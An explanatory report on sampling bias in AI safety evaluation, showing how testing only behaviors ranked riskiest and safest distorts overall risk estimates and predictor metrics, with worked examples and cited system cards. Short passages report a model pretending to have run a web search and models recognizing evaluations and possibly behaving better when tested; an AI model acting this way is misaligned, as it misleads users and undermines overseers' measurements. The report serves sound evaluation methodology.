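# Bias from testing only the AI behaviors predicted to be riskiest and safest

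## Why evaluators test the behaviors ranked highest and lowest for risk

AI evaluators usually want to draw a conclusion about a large collection of behaviors, scenarios or prompts (the pool) but can test only a small part of it. They can choose that part by scoring every item for risk with a method quicker than testing, then testing only the items with the highest and lowest scores. Statisticians call this an extreme-groups design. In this report, "the predictor" means whatever produces the scores, and "the middle" means the untested items with scores between the two extremes.

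Testing only the behaviors ranked highest and lowest for risk quickly finds failures and shows whether the predictor works at all. But it distorts estimates of the overall risk (the share of the whole pool that fails) and of the predictor's quality, which evaluators often want from the same results. Running more tests of the same kind does not reduce this distortion, because it comes from the choice of behaviors.

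Evaluators have to choose which behaviors to test because testing is expensive. A single test of an AI agent can involve many model calls, tool uses and runs of code. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, 2026) reports that running the coding agent GPT 5.2 Codex on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software-repair problems, cost $225, and running it on 100 selected tasks cost $47. Those sums are small, but developers pay them again whenever they change the model, the prompt or the tools and repeat the evaluation.

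Researchers have used several kinds of predictors. Asgari and colleagues had a language model read each task and rate its difficulty from 1 to 4, without seeing any agent's results. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (Broadwater and Broadwater, 2026) trained a classifier on features of the prompts and on the outcomes of five trial responses per prompt. A smaller model, called a surrogate model, can also stand in for a larger one. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to decide which inputs to test on the 70-billion-parameter version. *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked language models for the probability that training a given model on a given dataset would make it, for example, more deceptive or more sycophantic. Humans can also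 make the predictions. One replication project in the social sciences repeated the studies that a market of traders had ranked highest and lowest.

### A running example

Suppose a predictor has scored a pool of 1,000 scenarios for risk. If tested, 60 of the 100 highest-scoring scenarios would fail, as would 1 of the 100 lowest-scoring and 80 of the remaining 800. The overall risk is therefore 141 in 1,000, or 14.1%. The evaluator doesn't know how many scenarios in each group would fail and has money for only 100 tests, so they randomly pick 50 scenarios from the top 100 and 50 from the bottom 100.

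| Group | Scenarios | Would fail | Failure rate | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top scores | 100 | 60 | 60% | 50 |
| Middle | 800 | 80 | 10% | 0 |
| Bottom scores | 100 | 1 | 1% | 50 |
| Whole pool | 1,000 | 141 | 14.1% | 100 |

For simplicity, the example assumes that each scenario always passes or always fails. Real language models answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so a prompt can pass several times and then fail.

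### Finding failures, estimating risk, judging the predictor

An evaluator might run these 100 tests for any of three reasons. One is to find failures for developers to study and fix. Another is to estimate the overall risk, perhaps to help decide whether to release the model. The third is to learn how far the predictor's scores can replace testing in future.

An evaluator can measure a model's overall rate of unsafe responses accurately and still miss many of the prompts that produce them. Broadwater and Broadwater gave 5,694 prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark, to the model Qwen 2.5 7B. With five responses per prompt, 7.50% of the responses were unsafe, and with 150 per prompt, 7.54% were. But the number of prompts that had produced at least one unsafe response doubled, from 771 to 1,554. Five responses per prompt were therefore enough to estimate the overall rate, but they missed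 about half of the dangerous prompts found with 150.

Evaluators looking for failures test the top of the ranking because failures are more common there. In the running example, a test there uncovers a failure 60% of the time, against 14.1% for a scenario picked at random from the pool. Real evaluations can also benefit. When Asgari and colleagues spent a budget of 100 tasks on the SWE-bench Verified problems that a language-model judge rated hardest, the median agent failed on 53.0 of them, compared with 27.4 under random selection. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) describes a policy that also takes severity into account, so that a botched payment counts for more than a botched lookup, and that updates its choices as results come in. In a replay of recorded trials of 70 airline scenarios, the policy used 50 trials to recover 86% of the severity-weighted failures that could have been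 found with perfect foresight, while spreading the trials evenly recovered 25%. The advantage shrank as the budget grew, as expected, since an evaluator who can test nearly everything has little need for a ranking.

Evaluators add the bottom group for contrast, although neither of these methods sets out to test it and it is of little use for collecting failures. If the predictor works, the top group should fail more often than the bottom group. Comparing the two ends of the ranking increases statistical power, the chance that a study detects a relationship that really exists. A random sample of 100 from the example pool would contain about 10 scenarios from each group, while the extreme-groups design tests 50 from each. Five times as many tests in each group cut the standard error of the difference between their failure rates by more than half, and the difference itself is large because the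 groups lie as far apart as the ranking allows. The bottom group also helps evaluators check for overconfidence, since a cluster of failures among supposedly safe scenarios would show that the predictor misses some kinds of risk.

*Extreme Groups Designs* (Preacher, 2015), an encyclopedia entry on the method's use in psychology, lists this efficiency among the method's few clear benefits, with two conditions. The researcher must be interested in testing whether a relationship exists, and must be willing to assume that what is true at the extremes is also true in the omitted middle. An evaluator who wants to know more than whether the relationship exists does not meet the first condition, and one who tests only the extremes cannot check the assumption in the second.

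### What an estimate of overall risk needs

To estimate overall risk, an evaluator needs results that represent the whole pool. Asgari and colleagues measured how poorly a sample of hard cases does this. They had a judge score several factors of difficulty in SWE-bench Verified, then tested the hardest fifth. This selection method was the best at finding failures, but its estimate of an agent's success rate had a median error of 25.8 percentage points, compared with 3.3 for random selection. They tested only the top of the ranking. Adding a group from the bottom would lower the estimated failure rate, but by an amount unrelated to the failure rate in the middle.

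AI developers already publish results on hard cases separately from estimates for ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, reports tests built around conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports both results on a similar set of hard prompts and a forecast for ordinary use. To make the forecast, OpenAI sampled past ChatGPT conversations uniformly, had the new model generate a new final response to each, and graded those responses. It estimated that about 8.6 of every 100,000 conversation turns would violate its harassment policy, a rate that could not be inferred from scores on the hard prompts.

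Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared the two approaches against what happened after earlier releases. For types of disallowed content whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, the uniform sample predicted the direction of the change correctly in 92% of cases. The hard prompts did so in 54%, barely better than chance. Uniform sampling did not remove every error. One misbehavior, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times more frequent in GPT-5.4 than forecast. Williams and colleagues attributed this mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which choosing different conversations would not have fixed.

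### How to measure a predictor

Four measures of predictor quality are common in this field. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen pass, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for uninformative scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. Recall is the share of all failures that the predictor flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that fail. Calibration is how closely the predicted failure rates match the rates testers observe at each score. If a predictor is well calibrated, about one in ten of the items it scores at 10% will fail.

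After the first five responses, 4,923 AIRBench prompts had not yet produced a failure with Qwen. Broadwater and Broadwater's classifier ranked these prompts, and 201 of the 493 in the top tenth failed in the longer run, a precision of 40.8%. The longer run covered all 4,923 prompts, including those the classifier had ranked low or in between, and 790 of them failed. The recall was therefore 201 out of 790, or 25.4%. Testing only the top tenth would have given the precision but not the recall.

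Chen and colleagues used the AUC to compare forecasters of training failures. Leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a probability. A system that combined a language model's reading of the training data with a small statistical model scored 0.801. Accuracy would have been a poor measure, because only about 22% of the cases were failures and a forecaster who always answered "no" would have been right 78% of the time.

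A good AUC does not imply good calibration. Halving every probability a forecaster gives leaves the ranking and the AUC unchanged but makes the probabilities wrong. Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) therefore also report the Brier score in *PredictaBoard*, a benchmark for methods that predict which prompts a language model will get right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a success, 0 for a failure), and it penalizes poor calibration as well as poor ranking. They compute their measures on a random sample of the questions in their main dataset, so the results describe that dataset as a whole.

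Random selection is not always practical when the thing to detect is rare. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) tested how well a language model labels responses that could endanger a user's mental health. Because such responses are uncommon, the researchers deliberately chose a more balanced set of 644 for a human annotator to label. The human and the model agreed on 92.4% of the labels. The paper states that this figure describes agreement under its targeted sampling, not accuracy in the population. This caution applies at least as strongly to a sample from the two ends of a ranking.

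### Inclusion probability and weighting

An evaluator can still get a sound estimate of overall risk from a skewed sample if they know exactly how skewed it is. A catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a uniform sample of 1 million. For failures this rare, Williams and colleagues suggest skewing the sample toward likely failures and then correcting for the skew.

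The correction depends on the inclusion probability of each item: the chance, fixed by the design before any testing starts, that the evaluator tests that item. Inverse-probability weighting then counts each tested item in proportion to one divided by its inclusion probability. An item that had a 1 in 10 chance of selection counts ten times, because it represents about ten items like it, nine of which went untested. The standard formula is the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, which the statisticians Daniel Horvitz and Donovan Thompson published in 1952. For a failure rate it reads:

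**estimated overall risk = (1/N) × Σ (yᵢ / πᵢ)**

Here N is the number of items in the pool, yᵢ is 1 if item i failed and 0 if it passed, and πᵢ is the inclusion probability of item i. The sum includes only the tested items.

In an example pool of three scenarios, A has the highest risk score and would fail, B has the middle score and would also fail, and C has the lowest score and would pass. The true failure rate is 2/3. The evaluator can run only two tests, always tests A, and tosses a coin to choose between B and C. The inclusion probabilities are therefore 1 for A and 1/2 each for B and C.

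- If the coin picks B, both tests fail. A counts once and B counts twice, and the estimate is (1 + 2)/3 = 1.
- If the coin picks C, only A fails, and the estimate is (1 + 0)/3 = 1/3.

Neither estimate is right, but their average is 2/3, the true rate. An estimator is unbiased if its average over all the draws the design allows equals the true value, even though any single estimate may be wrong. The unweighted share of failures among the tested items would be 1 with B and 1/2 with C. That averages to 3/4, which is too high because the riskiest scenario is always in the sample.

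If the evaluator instead always tests A and C, the two extremes, without flipping a coin, A and C have inclusion probability 1 and B has inclusion probability 0. The estimate is then (1 + 0)/3 = 1/3 whether B passes or fails, although the true rate is 1/3 if B passes and 2/3 if it fails. Weighting cannot correct for an item with inclusion probability 0, because the item never enters the sample and its weight would be one divided by zero.

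Each item's chance of selection can be small, as long as it is above zero and known. Active testing, which Berrada and colleagues used their small surrogate model for, favors the items expected to be most informative, but it gives every untested item in the pool some chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. In the running example, the inclusion probability is 0.5 for each scenario in the top and bottom groups and 0 for each of the 800 in the middle. Any conclusion about those 800 therefore depends on an assumption about how they resemble the scenarios in the top and bottom groups.

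## How the estimate of overall risk goes wrong

In the running example, 30 of the 50 tests in the top group and 0.5 of the 50 in the bottom group end in failure on average. Dividing the total failures by the total tests gives a "naive rate" of 30.5%, more than twice the true rate of 14.1%.

### The size and direction of the error

Let T, M and B be the failure rates in the top group, the middle and the bottom group, and let m be the middle's share of the pool. The top and bottom groups are equal in size, so each makes up half of the remaining share, 1 − m. The true rate is then:

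**true rate = (1 − m) × (T + B)/2 + m × M**

An evaluator who runs equally many tests in the two groups gets, on average, a naive rate of (T + B)/2. Subtracting the true rate leaves:

**naive rate − true rate = m × [(T + B)/2 − M]**

The error therefore equals the middle's share of the pool times the gap between the average rate at the extremes and the rate in the middle. In the running example, it is 0.8 × (30.5% − 10%), or 16.4 percentage points.

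Splitting the tests unevenly adds a second distortion. With 80 tests on the behaviors predicted to be riskiest and 20 on those predicted to be safest, the naive rate would rise from 30.5% to 48.2%. Inverse-probability weighting can bring it back to 30.5%, but it can't correct the bias from leaving the behaviors in between untested.

The naive rate can be too high or too low, depending on M, which the evaluator has not measured. Evaluators therefore can't treat it as a cautious estimate, even though failures usually concentrate among the highest scores. If 40% of the middle failed instead of 10%, the true rate would be 38.1%, and the same tests would understate it by 7.6 points.

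| Failure rate in the middle | True overall rate | Naive rate | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 30.5% | +23.6 |
| 10% | 14.1% | 30.5% | +16.4 |
| 30.5% | 30.5% | 30.5% | 0 |
| 40% | 38.1% | 30.5% | −7.6 |
| 60% | 54.1% | 30.5% | −23.6 |

All five pools would produce the same test results, but they differ in how the failure rate changes along the ranking. If it rises in a straight line from the lowest score to the highest, the failure rate in the middle is exactly halfway between the rates at the extremes, and the error disappears. If only a small group of scenarios at the top is dangerous, the middle resembles the bottom and the naive rate is too high. If only a small group at the bottom is safe, the middle resembles the top and the naive rate is too low.

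### The range of overall rates that fits the results

The evaluator can still put bounds on the overall failure rate. Assuming for simplicity that the rates at the extremes are known to be 60% and 1%, the two groups contain 61 failures. The overall rate is then 61 in 1,000, or 6.1%, if nothing in the middle fails, and 861 in 1,000, or 86.1%, if everything there does. The evaluator can't narrow this range without an assumption about the middle. The Horvitz-Thompson formula, applied to these tests with N = 1,000, gives 6.1% on average, the bottom of the range, because it counts every scenario in the middle as a pass.

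Economists call this kind of reasoning partial identification. The analyst starts from weak assumptions and reports every value consistent with them and the data, instead of choosing a strong assumption that yields a single number. *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied it early in the pandemic, when health authorities mostly tested people who had symptoms or had been in contact with a known case. By April 6, 2020, about 0.5% of Illinois residents had taken a test. Without assumptions about the untested, the range for the state's infection rate was more than 99.5 percentage points wide.

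Manski and Molinari then assumed, which they considered highly credible, that the infection rate was no higher among untested people than among tested people. This narrowed the range for Illinois to between 0.1% and 51.7%, and for New York to between 0.8% and 64.5%. Their upper limits also allow for inaccurate tests, by supposing that between 10% and 40% of the people who tested negative had caught the virus. An AI evaluator whose grader overlooks some failures would need to make a similar allowance.

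The matching assumption for an extreme-groups design is that the middle fails at least as often as the bottom group and at most as often as the top group. In the running example, the overall rate must then lie between 6.9% and 54.1%, which is still a range of 47.2 percentage points. The width equals the untested share of the pool times the difference between the top and bottom groups' failure rates, m × (T − B), so a better predictor, which separates the extremes more sharply, makes the range wider. Testing only the top group, and assuming that the rest of the pool fails no more often, would give a range of 6% to 60%, so testing the bottom group as well narrows the range only a little.

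A stronger assumption narrows the range further. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) allows for different degrees of targeting in testing. With perfect targeting, no untested person has the disease. With no targeting, untested people have it as often as tested people do, and with perfectly wrong targeting, every untested person has it. The analyst chooses limits between these cases and calculates the resulting range. If an AI evaluator has reason to believe that the middle fails at most half as often as the top group, the upper limit in the running example falls from 54.1% to 30.1%, just enough to show that the naive rate of 30.5% is too high. Evidence for that belief has to come from outside the tests at the extremes, for example from an earlier model's results across the whole ranking. Fitting a curve through the extremes would give a single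 figure for the middle, but it requires assuming the curve's shape.

### When the middle fails more often than the top

The assumption is only that the middle scenarios' average failure rate lies between those of the extremes. It would still hold even if a cluster of 50 middle scenarios always failed, provided most of the other 750 passed. It would be false if the predictor were wrong about the middle scenarios as a whole.

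The estimate can go wrong when the predictor scores how dangerous a prompt looks, but the model fails on prompts whose danger is hard to see. For one evaluation of GPT-4.5 in 2025, OpenAI took the 200 public chat conversations in each category whose last user message scored highest on an automatic moderation tool. A conversation whose danger lies in its earlier messages could get a middling score. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built tests from such conversations about self-harm and violence, in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent. It calls them "especially challenging". A model that reliably refuses explicit requests but misses implied ones could fail more often on conversations with middling scores than on those with the highest scores.

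The ranking can also be out of date. Developers train new models to handle the prompts that old models failed on. A predictor trained on those failures will give its highest risk scores to the kinds of prompts that developers have worked hardest to address.

Third, the model may recognize the riskiest scenarios as tests. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 judge whether records of its own behavior came from an evaluation or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. If the scenarios ranked riskiest are mostly staged, and the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the failure rate measured on them will be too low.

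### Why more tests of the extremes do not help

Random error shrinks as the number of tests grows. With 50 tests from a group of 100, the standard error of the top group's failure rate is about 5 percentage points. Because the group makes up a tenth of the pool, its contribution to the overall rate has a standard error of only about half a point. The untested middle could contribute anywhere from 0 to 80 points. Testing every scenario in the two extreme groups would eliminate the random error but would not narrow that range.

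Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an identity that explains why sample size is such a poor remedy. For any sample, however the researcher obtained it, the difference between the sample average and the population average is the product of three terms:

**sample average − population average = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ**

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome across the population. The remaining term, ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample (1 or 0) and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a pass). It is positive if failures are overrepresented in the sample and negative if they are underrepresented. The identity is algebraic, so it holds however the sample was chosen.

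In the running example, σ is 0.348. With 100 tests from 1,000 scenarios, f is 0.1 and the square-root term is 3, so an error of 16.4 points corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.157. If the evaluator doubles the number of tests to cover all 200 scenarios at the extremes, the square-root term falls to 2. But ρ rises to about 0.236, because the sample now contains every scenario in the top group and still none from the middle. The error therefore stays at 16.4 points.

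Random selection keeps ρ close to zero. For a simple random sample, the average value of ρ² is 1/(N − 1), where N is the size of the population. In a pool of 1,000, the typical correlation is therefore about 0.03 in either direction, and the typical error with 100 tests is about 3.3 points. Meng also calculates the size of the random sample that would be as accurate as a given biased sample. The evaluator's 100 tests of the extremes estimate overall risk as accurately as between four and five random tests would, and the same is true of 200 tests of the extremes.

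A larger sample makes the wrong answer look more certain. An evaluator who treated the 100 results as a random sample would report a 95% confidence interval of about 21% to 40%. With 200 tests, the interval would shrink to about 24% to 37%. Neither interval contains the true value of 14.1%. Meng sums up the problem as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". In his main example, the 2016 US presidential election, he estimated a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting that support in a large survey. At that correlation, answers from 2.3 million people, or 1% of eligible voters, would be about as accurate as those from a random sample of 400.

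Extra tests reduce the error if they include scenarios from the middle of the ranking, but spreading the same number of tests more widely can also reduce it. Suppose the evaluator still runs 100 tests but draws them from the top 300 and the bottom 300 scenarios, and suppose failures in the middle are spread evenly along the ranking. The two wider groups fail at 26.7% and 7%, which gives a naive rate of 16.8%. The error falls from 16.4 percentage points to 2.7.

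An evaluator cannot calculate ρ from the sample alone, because the variable that records inclusion equals 1 for every item in the sample. Meng points out that ρ can be calculated once the true population average is known, as it is after an election, and that past values can then inform the next survey. AI developers can do something similar by forecasting how often a model will misbehave and then measuring how often it does after release.

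### Prompts kept because a model once failed on them

Many safety test sets leave out the prompts predicted to be safest. Developers collect prompts that have already caused failures and run new models on them. Like the top of a risk ranking, such a set overstates overall risk because it contains too many risky prompts. It also introduces a second error, because the original failures were partly due to chance.

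The running example shows the effect if each scenario in the top group fails on 60% of runs, each in the middle group on 10% and each in the bottom group on 1%. One run through the whole pool then produces 141 failures on average: 60 from the top group, 80 from the middle and 1 from the bottom. The developer keeps the 141 scenarios that failed as a test set and runs the same model on them again. About 36 of the 60 from the top group fail a second time, but only about 8 of the 80 from the middle. The failure rate on the test set falls from 100% to 31%, although the model has not changed.

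Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Items chosen for an extreme result tend to give a less extreme one when measured again, because the first result was partly luck, which does not usually repeat. In this example, selection still inflates the second rate, which is more than twice the true 14.1%. The test set also misses most failures. In a second run through the whole pool, about 97 of the 141 failures would come from scenarios that the developer left out because they passed the first time.

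Selection can also distort comparisons between models. Suppose a new model has the same overall failure rate as the old one, 14.1%, but its weak points are unrelated to the old model's. On the 141 kept scenarios, the old model fails 31% of the time and the new one about 14%. The developer would see the failure rate fall by more than half even though overall risk had not changed. Running the old model again removes the luck from its score but doesn't fix the comparison, because the test set still consists of the old model's weak points.

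OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes a test of factual accuracy on conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's. If any of the flagged errors came from GPT-5.4, part of that gain comes from choosing conversations in which GPT-5.4 had already made mistakes. OpenAI describes the conversations as especially prone to error and not representative of all traffic.

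The same issue arises with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on a fixed set of jailbreaks written by AI attackers that were instructed to defeat past GPT models. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused less often than Astra, which OpenAI says is expected given how the prompts were made. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that was not used in Astra's training. This helps show that Astra had not merely learned to resist particular attackers, but it does not make the comparison with the older models fair.

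### Failure rates on hard prompts and in real use

OpenAI's warning about GPT-6 Astra's results on hard prompts repeats one from earlier system cards, including GPT-5.4 Thinking's. In its 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent, OpenAI introduced a set of test conversations chosen to resemble production data and to be harder than the previous set. OpenAI gives a similar warning about Astra's tests for users under 18, which concentrate on difficult and unusual cases.

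A model can give unsafe responses far more often on hard prompts than in typical use. GPT-5.5 gave an unsafe response to 17.8% of the hard prompts about harassment. OpenAI estimated that 0.056% of the model's responses would violate the harassment policy in conversations broadly representative of recent traffic, which is about 1/320 of the rate on the hard prompts.

The gap varies in the figures Williams and colleagues published for GPT-5.4, so an evaluator could not correct for it by dividing every hard-prompt rate by the same number. The table compares the share of hard prompts that drew an unsafe response with the rate of violations measured after release.

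| Category | Unsafe on hard prompts | Violations per 100,000 turns in real use | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | about 330 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | about 1,230 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | about 60 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | about 150 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | none |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | none |

On the hard prompts, violations involving violence were much more common than those involving sexual content, but in real use those involving sexual content were eight times as common as those involving violence. The hard prompts produced no failures in the last two categories, although failures occurred in real use. Even a test set made entirely of difficult cases can therefore understate a risk.

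### Forecasting from representative conversations

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI use an alternative to hard prompts that they call deployment simulation. As in the GPT-5.6 forecast, the unreleased model writes new responses to a uniform sample of past conversations. An automated audit searches these responses for new kinds of misbehavior. A second AI model then grades each response using fixed instructions for every known category of misbehavior. The share of responses it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers grade the new model's real conversations in the same way.

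The study tracked 20 categories. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were mostly forms of deception or other misaligned behavior, such as inventing a tool's results. The data came from about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. It included only conversations from users who had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and excluded business accounts, API traffic and conversations with attached files.

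The researchers compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One used OpenAI's hard production prompts, called "Challenging Prompts", which exist for nine of the disallowed-content categories. The other assumed that each behavior would be as common in the new model as in the previous one.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of larger changes in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the hard prompts. Three of the hard prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0% unsafe, so the prompts could not predict any change. Without those three cases, the simulation was right 9 times out of 10 and the hard prompts 7 times out of 10, a much smaller difference. Across all 27 comparisons, including small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and the hard prompts 16 times.

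To forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates from its hard-prompt scores, the researchers had to convert the scores first. For each category, they fitted a line relating three earlier models' scores to their measured rates in real use, and applied it to GPT-5.4's score. Even with this conversion, the simulation's forecast was closer in 6 of 9 categories. Its largest advantages were in categories where the hard prompts had produced few or no failures. For non-violent wrongdoing, the converted score implied 0.7 violations per 100,000 turns and the simulation 12.0, while the actual rate was 11.4. For harassment, the converted score was closer. It implied 47.6 and the simulation 36.5, while the actual rate was 63.4.

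This second comparison is weaker evidence than it first appears. The team registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4's release, but improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), describes the forecasts simply as pre-registered. After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found and corrected an error that had made the hard-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. The advantage remained statistically significant, but its p-value rose from 0.006 to 0.047, and Williams and colleagues say the result should no longer count as confirmatory.

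The researchers had predicted that the simulation would beat the second baseline, which reuses the previous model's rates. It did so in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It beat the baseline in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so the old rate was already a good forecast. A developer with good records of the previous model therefore gains from simulation mainly when behavior changes, which nobody can know in advance. This result does not support using hard prompts, because the old rates come from a broad sample of real use.

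The simulation's largest error was in predicting how often the model would use its web browser as a calculator. It forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better forecast. To find the source of such errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 respond again to conversations from its own deployment, so that any difference from its real behavior had to come from the simulated environment and not from the choice of conversations. They concluded that with a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using conversations with the old model instead of the new one therefore did limited harm, at least between models this similar.

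OpenAI has since changed the simulation. While preparing to release GPT-5.6, it replayed GPT-5.5's deployment and found a median error of a factor of 1.2. It also reported that the changes prevented it from fairly checking the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5.

Evaluators outside a company rarely have access to its users' conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 random conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat is not a random sample of current use, and its users were talking to much older models. Even so, most of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of three of the real rate, whereas the unconverted hard-prompt rates for GPT-5.4 were often at least a hundred times too high.

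## How the predictor's measured quality goes wrong

An evaluator may also want to use the 100 tests to learn how far the risk scores can replace testing. Leaving out the middle group makes the predictor look better on some measures, worse on others, and the same on one. To work this out for the running example, we can treat the score as having three levels (top, middle and bottom) and assume the predictor flags the top group as dangerous.

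| Measure | Whole pool | Top and bottom groups only |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Recall (share of failures flagged) | 43% | 98% |
| Specificity (share of passes left unflagged) | 95% | 71% |
| Precision (share of flagged scenarios that fail) | 60% | 60% |
| Share of unflagged scenarios that pass | 91% | 99% |
| Correlation between score and failure | 0.38 | 0.64 |

### Why precision survives and recall does not

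To calculate recall, an evaluator has to know how many failures the predictor left unflagged. The pool contains 81 of these, 80 in the middle and 1 in the bottom group. Testing only the extremes can find only the one in the bottom group, so recall appears to be 60 out of 61 instead of 60 out of 141. With 50 tests in the bottom group, the evaluator has an even chance of missing that failure too and reporting 100% recall.

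Measured specificity, unlike measured recall, is too low. The middle contains 720 of the pool's 859 passes, and the predictor correctly left all of them unflagged. Without them, specificity falls from 819 out of 859 to 99 out of 139. Since the predictor flags nothing in the middle, leaving it out can only raise recall and lower specificity, but the size of the error depends on how many of the untested scenarios fail. With the same test results, true recall could be anywhere from 7%, if everything in the middle fails, to 98%, if nothing there does.

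Precision depends only on the flagged scenarios. The evaluator tests a random half of them, which fail at the same rate as the untested half. Selecting by score removes whole groups of scenarios from the data but does not change the failure rate at a given score. Recall combines several groups, so it is accurate only if each group appears in its true proportion.

The measured precision is correct only at the threshold the evaluator tested. If the developer later flags the top 300 scenarios, and failures are spread evenly through the middle, precision drops to 26.7%. The measured share of unflagged scenarios that pass is also wrong, because most unflagged scenarios are in the untested middle. An evaluator who trusted the 99% figure would expect 9 failures among the 900 unflagged scenarios, but there are 81.

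### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have the same problem when they compare a cheap diagnostic test with an expensive or invasive reference test, such as a biopsy. Doctors are more likely to order the biopsy for patients whose first test was positive. In *Verification Bias*, Alonzo (2014) traces the name "verification bias" to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes, and the older name "work-up bias" to 1978.

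Alonzo gives an example with 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The diagnostic test has a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 80% and a specificity of 90%. If doctors verify every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones, the sensitivity calculated from the verified patients is 98% and the specificity is 47%. Precision is 47% whether it is calculated from all the patients or only the verified ones.

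The effect can be just as large with real patients. In a study of 487 people who came to an emergency room with chest pain, doctors checked for coronary artery disease in 62.5% of those with a positive stress echocardiogram, an ultrasound of the heart under exertion, and in 6.9% of those with a negative one. Among the patients they checked, sensitivity was 74.1% and specificity was 65.0%. After a correction that assumes the decision to check depended only on the echocardiogram's result, Alonzo reports a sensitivity of 24.0% and a specificity of 94.4%, which means the test may have caught only about a quarter of cases.

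The problem persists in research on electronic health records, where algorithms pick out patients who probably have a disease and reviewers check some of the records. In simulations for *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026), estimates that ignored the records' unequal chances of review overstated sensitivity by 12.9 percentage points and understated specificity by 38.1. Machine-learning researchers use the term "selective labels" for cases where an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) connects the two literatures.

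The bias from an extreme-groups design is harder to correct than the bias in Alonzo's example. There, the verified negatives represented all the negatives, so the share of negative results that were correct stayed at 98%, and a correction was possible. But the AI evaluator's tests of the bottom group don't represent the behaviors in the middle.

### What happens to the AUC

The AUC in the running example is based on 121,119 pairs, each with one failure and one pass. Both scenarios come from the top or bottom group in only 7% of these pairs, and an AUC calculated on the extremes uses only those. Both scenarios come from the middle in 48% of the pairs.

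With three score levels, pairs within the middle are ties and count as half. Real scores usually have more levels, so the true AUC also depends on how well the predictor ranks cases within the middle. The AUC for the pool would be 0.96 if the predictor ranked all 80 failures there above all 720 passes, and 0.48, slightly worse than chance, if it ranked them all below. Testing only the extremes could not distinguish these two predictors.

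Alonzo notes that the AUC among verified patients can be too high or too low. The running example can produce either error. If 1% of the middle failed instead of 10%, the pool's AUC would be 0.91, and the 0.85 measured at the extremes would be too low. The pool's AUC would be higher because the middle would be almost all passes, and most failures would rank above them.

Even with complete data, a high AUC can come mostly from easy comparisons. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a language-model agent to state at each step how likely it was to complete its task. Training raised the AUC on recorded runs in three simulated environments from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a simple predictor that used only the step number and output length reached between 0.79 and 0.86, and beat the trained agent in two of the three environments. In a further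 experiment, Hathidara compared attempts at the same task and found that the agent was better at recognizing tasks it would fail than at telling a successful attempt from a failed one. An evaluator who tests only the behaviors predicted to be riskiest and safest also keeps the comparisons that should be easiest.

### Correlation and slope

A correlation depends on how widely the scores are spread as well as on how strongly they are related to failure. For a straight line fitted through the data:

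**correlation = slope × (standard deviation of scores / standard deviation of outcomes)**

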